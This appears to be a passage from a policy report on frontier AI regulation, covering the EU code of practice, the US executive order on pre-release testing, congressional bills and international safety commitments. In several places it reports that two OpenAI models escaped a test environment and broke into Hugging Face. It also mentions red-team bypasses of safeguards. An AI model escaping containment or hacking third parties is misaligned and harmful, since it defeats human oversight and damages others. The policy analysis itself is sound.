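The condition on the public summaries lets a developer argue that no summary is necessary. Even when it publishes one, it can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The code informs officials, and for now California's law complements it by requiring large American developers to publish their frameworks.

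Confidential reports also make it hard to tell whether the system works. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint doesn't prove that OpenAI missed a deadline, and the public has no easy way to find out whether it did.

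### Who signed, and why

Signing the code gives a company an easier way to prove compliance and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were also expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory has failed in its duties under the Act.

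About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission now lists 21 that have signed all of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Of the seven frontier developers on Sexton's list, four have signed all of it, xAI has signed one chapter, and Meta and DeepSeek have signed none of it.

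xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter in July 2025, saying that it "supports AI safety" (quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*). It considered the code's other requirements harmful, Outlook Business (2025) reported, and objected particularly to those on copyright. This is consistent with its lawsuit against California's training-data law. The Act's transparency and copyright duties still bind xAI.

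Meta refused to sign at all. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The complaint about going beyond the Act has some basis. The Act's article on systemic risk requires developers to evaluate their models, but doesn't itself require them to hire outside evaluators or forecast when their models will become more dangerous. The complaint about legal uncertainty is less convincing, since a company that doesn't sign has to work out for itself how to comply with a law much vaguer than the code. Fourteen months later, Mark Zuckerberg drafted the White House accord, which also calls for outside evaluators but has no regulator to enforce it. Meta may therefore have objected as much to who enforces the rules as to what they require.

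The Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal suggests that companies had a choice, although the prospect of closer scrutiny must have put some pressure on them.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to simplify the AI Act, which became law in July 2026. News coverage of the "delay" to the AI Act could easily mislead people about frontier models, because the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI *systems*, which are products used for sensitive purposes such as sorting job applications or assisting in surgery. Those rules now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Omnibus also gave companies until December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output of content generators that were already on sale.

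It did not change the timetable for general-purpose *models*, so the Commission still gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as an OpenAI chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model. The office can inspect those companies' premises in the EU. The Commission lost its power to give a code of practice general legal validity through a formal act, but it must still publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

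### Cost, delay and vagueness

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the AI Act overregulates and that the Omnibus made changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo mainly objects to the rules for high-risk systems, but people make the same objection to the duties for frontier models. The usual reply is that the largest developers already do much of what the code asks. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compare companies' existing practices with the chapter's measures one by one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had safety frameworks and published test results before the code existed, so for them the code mostly adds fuller reports and more outside testing.

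This reply works less well for companies just above the threshold. The code lets smaller firms write shorter reports, and a developer can skip outside testing for a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model". But the developer needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, so in practice it must use one of its own or an open model it knows enough about. A newcomer may therefore have nothing suitable to compare its first model with, whereas Google can use last year's Gemini. Raising the threshold would probably help newcomers more than simplifying the forms.

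The worry about delayed releases is that Europeans will get new models later than everyone else. Google held back its chatbot Bard in the EU in 2023 after questions from Ireland's data protection regulator, and Apple postponed AI features there in 2024, citing EU competition rules. Both delays came before the AI Act's duties for models began to apply in August 2025, so they aren't evidence about the effect of those duties. Developers also have the option of sending the full Model Report late, so paperwork alone shouldn't hold up a launch. The code is meant to delay a release when the developer can't yet argue that the risks are acceptable.

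A company that stays out of Europe altogether is a harder problem, because the Act's duties for models apply only once a company puts the model on the EU market. If the company stays out, Europeans lose a useful product and the AI Office is not entitled to a Model Report, but criminals elsewhere can still use the model to attack a European hospital. Staying out of a market as large as Europe for long would be expensive, but a developer might well launch in the United States a few months before Europe, and most of the risk would arrive with the US launch.

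Much of the code depends on the word "appropriate", which it defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. That definition is too vague to give companies much help in deciding how to comply. The code's defenders can answer that loose wording lets the required standard rise over time, because developers often have to match the state of the art. Other organizations can also fill in the details. METR has published a template with sample wording for a framework, including a risk level for models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own (METR), although the code doesn't require anyone to use it.

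Vague duties are tolerable if a competent regulator interprets them, so a lot depends on the AI Office's staff. The chapter praised them but said there were few of them, and that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier. It called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole, with much higher pay for technical experts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a later report by the think tank Pour Demain, which also found the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus promises the office "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

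The authors had also asked for a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, and they got at least part of what they wanted. By August 2026 the Commission had opened one, along with a way for businesses that build on a model to complain about its developer. Without enough staff, officials may depend on such tips to decide which of the long reports to read closely.

### South Korea's lighter version

South Korea also has binding duties, but with much weaker penalties. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The safety duties apply to advanced AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a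 local representative. The ministry can investigate and order corrections, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000). For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine of 3% would be $600 million. The South Korean government also said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

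## The view that government should test and approve models before release

Some people think a government should have to approve at least the most dangerous frontier models before people can use them. Neither the European Commission nor South Korea's science ministry has to approve a frontier model before release. In 2026 the United States moved towards government approval, under an executive order that states that it does not create a licensing system.

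### The case for approval

The simplest argument for government testing and approval before release is that disclosure comes too late. California lets a developer publish its report on the day it releases a model, and the EU's AI Office may have to wait another three weeks for the full test results. If the virology model in the earlier example could help novices make a pathogen, officials might learn this only after some novices had used it.

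The argument for government testing and approval before release is much stronger for models whose weights people can download, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026 under government pressure. Even so, the main disputes so far have been about models that the developer hosts.

Supporters also argue that companies shouldn't judge their own tests. "No industry gets to police itself," Sara Jacobs, a Democratic congresswoman from California, said in a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms. Government approval of models before release would resemble the regulation of medicines,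 which drug companies can't sell until regulators have approved them. In November the Associated Press compared AI testing with the car crash tests run by American road safety officials, in a story ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That comparison is less close, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and officials mostly crash cars that are already on sale.

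Finally, governments know things that companies don't, such as where military networks are weak and how foreign hackers work. Nuclear weapon designs are classified, so a company would need the government's help to test realistically whether its model could assist with one. The argument is weaker for biology, where much of the relevant knowledge is published and companies can hire the same experts as governments.

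These arguments don't all lead to licensing. An independent assessor could replace the company as judge, and officials who had run a classified test could warn the developer about the result. Licensing adds the rule that a model stays off the market if officials do nothing. If officials can only block releases, a model they haven't looked at goes on sale. An understaffed agency would therefore delay releases under licensing, but would miss dangerous models if it could only block them.

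### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a testing process and a voluntary scheme for developers. The scheme has four steps:

1. A developer asks the government to assess a model, which may still be under development.
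2. Officials measure the model's "advanced cyber capabilities" through a classified benchmarking process.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, consults other officials and decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together.

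The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. If a developer gives officials a covered model on 1 March, a bank or an electricity company on the list of partners might get it on 31 March and use it to find flaws in its own software. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for such flaws and distribute repairs. It sets no date for public release and doesn't specify what happens if officials dislike what they find.

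The order defines a covered model by its hacking ability, not by the compute used to train it. A much smaller model than those California's threshold captures could be covered if it was very good at hacking, while one trained with ten times the threshold could be exempt if it was poor at it. The virology model wouldn't be covered for its virology skills, however much it helped novices. This definition suits an order about cybersecurity, but it leaves out much of what worries people who want government testing.

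The lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the signed order with a draft that Trump rejected in May. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. The signed order added the commerce secretary to the people the agencies must consult.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An article in Just Security, an online journal of national security law, argues that Trump couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement without citing an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. But section 3(c) applies only to the section itself and doesn't bar the government from using its other powers to stop a release.

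### From June to October

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, applying export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, this forced Anthropic to remove them from public access. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reported that the trigger was apparently a report from Amazon about a way around a model's safeguards. It called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on formal tests or agreed thresholds.

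The legal basis looks weak. American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. An essay on a Harvard Law Review blog calls this a strained way to control a model, partly because people have only potential access to answers the model hasn't yet written, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access doesn't count. The department could in principle have put the models themselves on its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights was due to come from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration cancelled in May 2025.

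Two weeks after the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. On 26 June it announced that it would first release the model to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. It had disclosed their participation to officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says that the federal government had vetted the partners. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

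The administration reportedly finished the order's voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, listed things outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who is allowed to see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

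Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that all this amounts to licensing without a statute. No single step creates a licence, but the government sets the standards, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public can have a model. A company that has just seen its rival lose two products is unlikely to treat the next request as optional. A centre-right think tank has made a similar argument. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's announcement, called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The law firm Ropes & Gray, which advises companies on the order, was more restrained. Its *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the order as "voluntary in form" but noted that it sets up a good deal of machinery, such as the NSA's benchmarks.

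The White House says it does not approve releases. The text of the order supports this, and OpenAI described what it received as a request. No law required OpenAI to wait, and in theory it could have refused and waited to see whether the government would act. But a lawsuit over export controls could take a year, and by then the model would be out of date, so even a legally doubtful threat can be effective.

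"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of what happened to the two companies during those few weeks. It is harder to say whether it describes a lasting system, because two cases don't show that every developer now waits for permission, and the document that might settle the question is secret.

### CAISI and its independence

The executive order gives the main decisions to the NSA. It doesn't name CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, although it has the agencies consult the institute CAISI belongs to. Yet CAISI has more experience of testing frontier models for developers than most of the government. OpenAI and Anthropic have let it test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida.

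OpenAI proposed in its June blueprint to strengthen CAISI and make it the government's leading institution for evaluating frontier models and measuring how far AI has begun to improve itself, according to a summary by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

CAISI, now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is poorly equipped to test and approve models. According to the Associated Press story, it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. If five developers each released four major models a year, CAISI would have $500,000 per model, which would also have to cover salaries and rent. In April a new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute is filling in. CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely models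 perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently started asking CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a consistent account from The Information, which reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to a senior Commerce official, the commerce secretary had invited the two men to help manage CAISI six months earlier. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI.

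Critics fear that the White House could change or bury inconvenient findings to please the industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could easily be true. CAISI was never fully independent, since the commerce secretary also works for the president. But a formal chain of command leaves a record of who overruled whom, and published reports would let outsiders notice if findings became more favourable to companies. CAISI currently has neither safeguard. This matters less while it only gives advice, but it would matter a great deal if Congress let CAISI decide what companies may build.

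### Three bills in Congress

One of the three serious bills before Congress in December would come close to requiring the government to test and approve models before release. Hashim and colleagues find that the three bills share a common structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from the drafts Congress was considering in the summer.

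| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| Stage in early December | Discussion draft | New Senate bill | Revision of a July bill |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
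| Is approval needed before release? | No, but the commerce secretary could block a release | Yes | No, but the government could block dangerous models |
| Binding federal safety standards | Yes | Through the licensing process | No |
| Direct limits on automated AI research | Yes | No | No |

MONITOR is the only one of the three with a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The bill's sponsor, Senator Adam Schiff, had been moving towards this position since at least September. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that the law should require them everywhere.

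SAFE wouldn't require developers to have a licence, but it is stricter in most other ways. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, as well as before release. A licence that covers only public release doesn't address models that escape from a company's own test environment, as two OpenAI models did in July. The bill would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would presumably cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, but perhaps not the hospital attack in the earlier example, where the model did what the criminals intended.

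SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or the resources the developer puts into building them. For example, CAISI might stop a company from more than tripling its training compute in a year. It could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as SAFE became law, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months, or until September 2028 if Congress passed it in March 2027. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. But CAISI could hardly put evaluators inside every large developer next spring on $10 million a year, so a shorter deadline would also require a much larger budget.

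FRONTIER is closer to the state laws. The July text, in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines catastrophic risk in much the same words as California's SB 53. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that version had three tiers:

- Every developer above 10²⁶ operations would publish transparency reports and report incidents.
- Those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also register, publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year.
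- At $5 billion and $10 billion, a developer would also need a verification organisation to assess it continuously. About five companies were that large.

The July version would therefore have licensed the testers but not the models. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), whereas California's law caps the penalty for each violation.

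Private testers would help with the shortage of government staff, and several organisations could compete to develop better tests. But a developer that can choose its tester will be tempted to choose a lenient one, and a tester with only five possible clients will be reluctant to lose any of them. Letting the regulator revoke a tester's licence would help if the regulator was willing to use that power. Government evaluators don't depend on developers for business, but they answer to the president and may face political pressure.

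### Objections to approval

Delay is a drawback of any licensing system. Stratfor warns that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. The harm from delay depends partly on whether officials review models before release or before internal use. Suppose a developer finishes a model every six months and each pre-release review takes 30 days. Every release comes 30 days late, but if the company can keep working on the next model in the meantime, it still produces two a year and loses a month of its lead only once. A review before internal use slows the company more, because it can't use the new model to help build the next one until the review ends, so the delays accumulate. Supporters of SAFE might welcome that slowdown.

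Late releases can also hurt the people whom the tests are meant to protect. A hospital could use a model that finds software flaws to repair its own network before criminals attack it. Giving trusted partners early access helps only those partners, who are unlikely to include every small hospital. A law could also limit delay by allowing a model's release if officials miss a deadline, but an overworked agency would then let some models be released without examining them.

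It is also hard to require approval without **giving large companies an advantage**. OpenAI can pay specialists to deal with officials for months, while a newcomer might run out of money. Disclosure laws can spare small companies much of the paperwork, but a licensing law can't sensibly exempt a small company's model if it is just as dangerous as a large one's. The government could charge small companies lower fees or test their models for free. Under the present arrangement, companies that already talk to the White House can also learn what officials want, and the partners it accepts get new models before their competitors.

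**Political favouritism** worries people of different politics. The James Madison Institute expects any point of control over releases to become "a tool of political power". It prefers a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, in which companies would voluntarily share models with CAISI a few weeks before release. Conner, who wants Congress to act, imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while denying it to the Democratic National Committee. Conner also worries that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president has invested. Neither has happened. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court when it restricted the company's models, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it was worried about safety or retaliating.

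This objection applies to all licensing, but much more strongly to the current system. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for restricting a model, with independent checks that developers meet the standards. Conner asks for mandatory disclosure of any restriction, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overturn it. These measures would make favouritism harder to hide but wouldn't remove it, since judges often defer to the executive on national security and a company can struggle to rebut classified evidence. SAFE would give its blocking power to the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss.

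**Secrecy about the rules**, by contrast, is a fault only of the present arrangement. The tests themselves may need to be secret, because a published hacking test could reveal real weaknesses, and developers could train their models to pass it. Publishing the procedure carries no such risk. One critic, in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, objects that most staff at AI companies don't have security clearances, so even the people building a model may not know how the government will judge it. The administration could keep every benchmark classified and still tell developers which kinds of model the rules cover, how long a review can take and whom to ask for reasons if it rejects a model.

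## The view that duties should be agreed between countries

If Washington published its procedure, American developers would know what to expect, but other governments would still have no part in the decision. A model that American officials approve may go on sale in Frankfurt and Nairobi the same day, and one that they restrict may become unavailable in both. The fifth position is that countries should agree on developers' duties. Efforts to reach agreement have so far produced several sets of company promises, one treaty and a network of public testing institutes.

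### Why one country might not be enough

A model can easily do harm outside the country that regulates its developer. In the hospital example, the criminals, the hospital and the developer could be in three different countries. If the developer has to report the attack only to its own government, the hospital's government may never learn that the criminals used a model. In a UK government press release from May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Lee Jong-ho, then South Korea's science minister, said that AI safety "cannot be achieved by the efforts of a single country or company alone".

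Supporters also worry that strict rules in one country will only push development to others. This is a good argument about limits on development but a fairly weak one about disclosure. The EU's duties apply to any company that sells a model there, so a developer can't avoid them by training the model in Texas. But a cap on how fast developers may scale up, like the one the SAFE Act would allow, could leave a country's developers behind. Suppose one country lets its developers triple their training compute each year while a rival's developers, starting from the same level, quadruple theirs. After three years the first group's compute will have grown 27-fold and the rival's 64-fold, giving the rival about 2.4 times as much. Few legislatures would tolerate that for long unless the rival accepted a cap too.

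Finally, common rules would spare companies conflicting demands. The EU and California, for example, differ on when a developer must report stolen weights. Companies can cope with that difference, and a shared definition and reporting form would remove it. Contradictory rules are harder to cope with. CSIS notes that the June export controls on Mythos and Fable shut out everyone who wasn't an American citizen. Yet the European code expects developers to give independent evaluators, many of whom are European, access to their most capable models. To resolve that conflict, governments would have to agree on whose testers may see which models.

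### The Seoul commitments

Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged there that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul six months later, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that four more had joined by March 2025. The signatories include all seven companies on Sexton's list of frontier developers except DeepSeek. Neither the European code nor the White House accord covers as many.

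Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In the full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agree to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and to explain how they chose them. They also agree to describe how they will keep risks below the thresholds and what they will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", they promise not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep the risks low enough, which is stricter than anything in SB 53.

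The text's provisions on outside scrutiny are much weaker. Companies may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess their models, so a company could comply by saying that none do. The text doesn't mention incident reporting.

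The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments but took on no role in judging whether companies kept them, and nobody else has that job. Private researchers have done some of this checking. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company it assessed a score below 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate.

Governments could have made AI companies' risk thresholds less subjective. At the Seoul summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as help with building biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government. A shared threshold would let outsiders say that a company's own limit was too lax. But the European and American rules that followed still let each company set its own thresholds.

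### Hiroshima, New Delhi and China

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023 through its Hiroshima process. The code lists eleven actions, including testing models before release, watching for misuse afterwards, reporting publicly on what models can and can't do, and sharing information about incidents. Any organisation can follow the code, but at first it was hard to tell which ones did. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire for organisations to describe what they have done under the code.

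The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't audit them. The first batch came from about twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, several Japanese technology companies and a school. Because everyone answers the same questions, readers can at least compare companies and notice when one avoids a question. But they can learn little about whether a particular model is safe from an answer such as "we conduct extensive red-teaming".

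At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies made a different kind of promise. The Asia Group names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere among the participants, along with four Indian developers. One commitment is to share anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, which governments could use in making policy, as IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) reports. The other is to improve how they evaluate models in different languages and cultural settings.

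Both commitments are voluntary, and although Fortune (2026) called them "safety commitments", neither is about dangerous capabilities. The second could still help with safety, because filters that work well in English sometimes fail in languages with less training data.

The change of subject was part of a trend. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the summits began with existential risk at Bletchley and broadened from there. CSIS notes that their names changed too, from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in New Delhi. A broader agenda gives more countries a reason to attend, because many governments have no frontier developer to regulate but do care whether AI works in their languages. But a broader agenda also leaves less time for the work, begun in Seoul, of defining developers' duties.

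In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance with close ties to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test models for weaknesses before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety practices and fund research on frontier risks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* cites a Carnegie article on how closely these mirror the Seoul commitments. One important difference is that the Chinese commitments do not include naming the threshold at which a company would stop.

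DeepSeek has signed the Chinese document, so all seven companies on Sexton's list have now promised to test their models for serious risks. The alliance can't fine its members, but Chinese law already requires them to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public. The assessment mostly covers content the authorities forbid, so it probably reveals little about whether a model could help make a weapon.

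### A treaty that binds states

All of these are promises by companies. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU, has drawn up a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. The treaty binds a state only if that state ratifies it, and it takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified.

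A state that ratifies the treaty must ensure that its public authorities use AI consistently with human rights. For private companies, it can either apply the treaty's obligations directly or deal with the risks through "other appropriate measures". It must also have a domestic oversight body and report regularly to a conference of all the parties. The treaty exempts national security and most research and development.

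The treaty therefore adds little to a frontier developer's duties. It does not require developers to publish a safety framework, test for dangerous capabilities or report the theft of a model's weights. It shows that states can agree on binding rules about AI, but they did so by leaving each other a lot of freedom in how they deal with private companies.

### What the institutes do with their access

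In Seoul, ten countries and the EU also signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. A network of government AI institutes followed in November 2024. Its ten founding members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU, but not China. In December 2025 the members replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

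The network has no inspectors and no right to access developers' models. Each institute negotiates its own access, and the network helps them compare methods. In its first joint exercise, several institutes ran similar tests on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download. Comparing methods matters because if two institutes get different scores for the same model, a developer can dismiss whichever one it dislikes.

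The British and American institutes have done most of the work on unreleased models, but it started slowly. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to allow testing of their systems before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of them had not yet given access. By the end of that year, the two institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI for biological, cyber and software skills, and tried to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's.

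The developer gets the findings and decides what to do about them. In September 2025 OpenAI said the British institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. It also said the American institute had found a way for an attacker to take control of computers that ChatGPT Agent was using, and that OpenAI had fixed the problem within one business day. These are the best results reported from any international arrangement on frontier AI. But neither institute could have stopped a release if OpenAI had ignored the reports.

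### From a promise in Seoul to a legal duty

Companies' promises can still matter if legislators later turn them into law. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, for example, reappeared in the EU's code of practice in July 2025 and in SB 53 two months later.

| | Seoul, 2024 | European code, 2025 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one | Give it to the AI Office, and publish a summary if needed | Publish it and follow it |
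| Danger thresholds | Set by the company, with reasons | Set by the company, but measurable | Set and described by the company |
| If safeguards aren't good enough | Don't develop or deploy | Don't proceed until the risk is acceptable | Do what the framework says |
| Outside testers | Explain their role, "if at all" | Required, with exceptions | Describe any use of them |
| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

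The promise not to deploy a dangerous model survived in Europe but not as a general duty in California.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. By March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks. The summit's public deadline probably hurried the other nine, though some might have written one anyway. The summit also gave legislators a duty to copy that most large developers had already accepted, which made it harder for those companies to call the duty impractical.

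Some supporters had hoped for this from the start. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said in the UK government's press release that the commitments help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

If legislators mainly copy what companies have agreed to, companies have a reason to agree to little. Of the nine sets of rules and proposals that CSIS compared, the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law, and the most demanding ones failed. CSIS also found that the rules share a core of frameworks, risk assessments, safeguards and disclosure, but differ in which models and harms they cover. The Seoul summit spread the idea of a framework quite successfully but did much less to make the frameworks alike.

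### When a major state stands apart

The most obvious objection to international agreements is that they do little if the United States or China stays out. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

The two governments refused to sign for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and didn't deal properly with national security. The declaration put no specific duties on developers, so the refusals changed little in practice. Although their government didn't sign, American companies make up nine of the twelve on METR's list of published frameworks.

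Events in September 2026 are much better evidence for the objection. On 9 September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, as it is now called. Some people in Britain feared that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

Two weeks later, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and the model Anthropic had held back was Mythos 5.1. A senior American official told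 Politico that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing models with partners, because "they're American companies".

The security reason has some merit, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws could endanger American networks if it leaked before their owners had fixed the flaws. But the British institute belongs to an ally and had been testing unreleased models for about two years. It is also much better funded than CAISI, and the request made it go second. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and plans to release it on 31 March. If both governments start testing on 1 March, each gets 30 days. If the Americans go first and take all 30, the British can't test the model before its release.

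The Seoul commitments gave the companies no good reason to refuse. Under them, developers should share sensitive information with trusted actors, "including their respective home governments", as appropriate. The commitments define a home government as that of the country where a company is headquartered, which is the United States for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A promise to be open with governments is much less useful to other countries if one government can ask for an exception.

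On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request and that developers could again share models with the British before release. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the Straits Times, described this as a sign of a softer stance on international safety work. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented. The administration had made the request informally and apparently withdrew it the same way, so it could make another when the next worrying model appears.

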